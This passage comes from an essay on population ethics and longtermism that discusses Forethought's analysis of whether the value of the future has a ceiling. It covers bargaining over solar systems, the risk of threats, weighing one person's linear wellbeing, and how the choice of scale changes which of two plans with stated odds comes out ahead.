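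The timing of such a deal could matter greatly. Someone whose personal wants level off quickly while her moral values stay nearly linear might happily accept modest riches today in exchange for her claim on distant stars. Once she is rich, her remaining wants are the linear ones, and a million solar systems will no longer satisfy her. Forethought points out that the same bargaining procedure would then give a different result.

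It isn't clear how many people would change in this way. Forethought estimates that billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that return. If getting rich made people spend most of their money on moral aims, we might expect them to give more.

### What could break the deal

A deal doesn't help if one side can profit by threatening the other. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, so she threatens to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he hands over his resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he is worse off than if Alice had never existed.

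Threats that are carried out would be especially damaging by the values of people who put separate ceilings on good and bad. For them, one miserable solar system can cancel half the value of all the good in the universe, and a million can cancel nearly all of it. A lasting agreement would therefore need rules about suffering in everyone's territory. Forethought concludes that if people devote even a small but meaningful fraction of resources to carrying out threats, a mostly great future is likely only on views that subtract bad from good before applying a ceiling and do not weigh bad much more heavily than good. Forethought says it has not studied threats in depth, and that researchers publish little on them because knowing about them can make them more likely.

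The deal also assumes that the first group doesn't mind what happens to the other stars. Someone who thinks galaxies should stay wild, or who fears that settlement will spread suffering, would not be content with a million solar systems if others settled the rest. If such people were the majority, they could ban settlement altogether. The linear group would then lose nearly everything, and no division of territory could prevent this, because the majority objects to settlement itself.

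Two groups with linear values have less to trade. If each wants to fill the universe with temples to its own god, splitting the stars evenly gives each group 50% of its maximum, which is no better to either than an even chance of having them all. Similar values can leave even less to trade. Forethought observes that a worshipper has more to gain from bargaining with an environmentalist than with someone devoted to a rival god. Some linear values combine well, though. If one group wants bliss and another wants wisdom, and a society of blissful and wise people would give each group 80% of its maximum, both would prefer that to splitting the stars.

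Finally, bargaining can benefit a view only if someone with bargaining power holds it. If a handful of people control advanced AI, perhaps none of them will have linear moral values.

### One person with linear values

People could maximise the sum of everyone's wellbeing instead of bargaining. MacAskill points out that if even one person's wellbeing is linear in resources, the sum and the average are linear too, because once others have enough, every further star can go to that person. Such a person need not exist yet, since a future society could create one.

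He is right that every extra star then adds the same amount. But the amount lost with the stars depends on how steep that one person's line is. Suppose there are 8 billion people whose wellbeing saturates at 1 each, with k = 1, and one more person whose wellbeing rises by an amount *a* for every solar system.

If a is 10⁻¹², the best division gives each of the 8 billion about a million systems and the last person nearly all of the 10²². The 8 billion then have a combined wellbeing of about 8 billion, and the last person has about 10 billion. Losing 99% of the resources cuts the total from about 18 billion to 8.1 billion, a loss of 55%. If a is 10⁻²², so that the last person would also reach exactly 1 by owning everything, the same loss of resources reduces the total by less than a billionth, which shows that value can be linear in the last star and still depend very little on most of the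 stars.

Choosing *a* means comparing one person's wellbeing with another's, and no survey of preferences measures that. Letting people report their own *a* would also be unwise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that maximising everyone's combined preferences gives people an incentive to misreport them, and here anyone could win most of the universe by claiming steep linear preferences.

### Which mistake costs more?

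An AI developer or a government might have to act without knowing whether value has a ceiling. When claiming more space requires giving up almost nothing, wrongly assuming a ceiling is much worse than wrongly assuming there is none. Suppose humanity already has a million solar systems and could claim the rest at no risk. If people decline because they think they have enough, but value is linear in resources, they lose all but one part in 10¹⁶ of what they could have had. Claiming the rest would waste some effort if value has a low ceiling.

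When getting more space requires a gamble, being wrong in either direction about how value scales can lose almost all the expected value. Suppose the choice is between a guaranteed million systems and a 1% chance of all 10²², with extinction otherwise. If value is linear, taking the guaranteed million gives up 99.999999999999% of the expected value. If value saturates with k = 1, gambling gives up 99% of it, as well as probably killing everyone alive.

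Less extreme choices can also depend on the shape. Forethought imagines that bioweapons create a 1% risk of extinction. A world government could remove the risk, but its authoritarian rule would permanently reduce the value of civilisation by 5%. Forethought thinks the world should refuse, since a 99% chance of full value is better than a guaranteed 95% of it. But suppose the 5% is a reduction in the total amount of good, and value reaches its ceiling at far less good than humanity would produce. The reduction would then hardly matter, and the world should accept. Wrongly assuming a ceiling would lose four percentage points of expected value in this case, compared with one for wrongly assuming there is none.

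These comparisons take each view's own maximum as the measure of loss. Weighing the views against each other again depends on the choice of scale, as Moorhouse and MacAskill show by comparing two plans:

- The cautious plan has a 90% chance of a utopia around one star, a 5% chance of a near-best future and a 5% chance of extinction.
- The ambitious plan has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of the worst future.

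The table applies their illustrative values to these chances, counting a near-best future as 1 and extinction as 0. The worst future is worth −10,000 on the view with no floor and −1 on the other two.

| View | Cautious plan | Ambitious plan |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Ceiling and floor | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Ceiling, no floor | 0.77 | −999 |
| Average of the three | 0.53 | −333 |

On this scale, the ambitious plan is far worse than extinction. But on both the linear view and the view with no floor, the badness of suffering is proportional to its amount, so the worst future should arguably have the same value on both. That requires multiplying the linear row by 10,000, which changes the averages to about 167 for the cautious plan and 1,667 for the ambitious one, making the ambitious plan ten times better. A third method, which gives each view the same spread of values across possible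 futures, puts the two plans close together, with the cautious one slightly ahead.

Philosophers have not agreed on how to choose among these scales, so plans that do well on several of them are more attractive. Setting aside a million solar systems for people who think value has a low ceiling gives up only one part in 10¹⁶ of the value on the linear view, so it is worth doing even for someone who is nearly certain that value is linear. Forethought recommends this kind of concession, along with serious efforts to prevent threats, even when those efforts require sacrifices.
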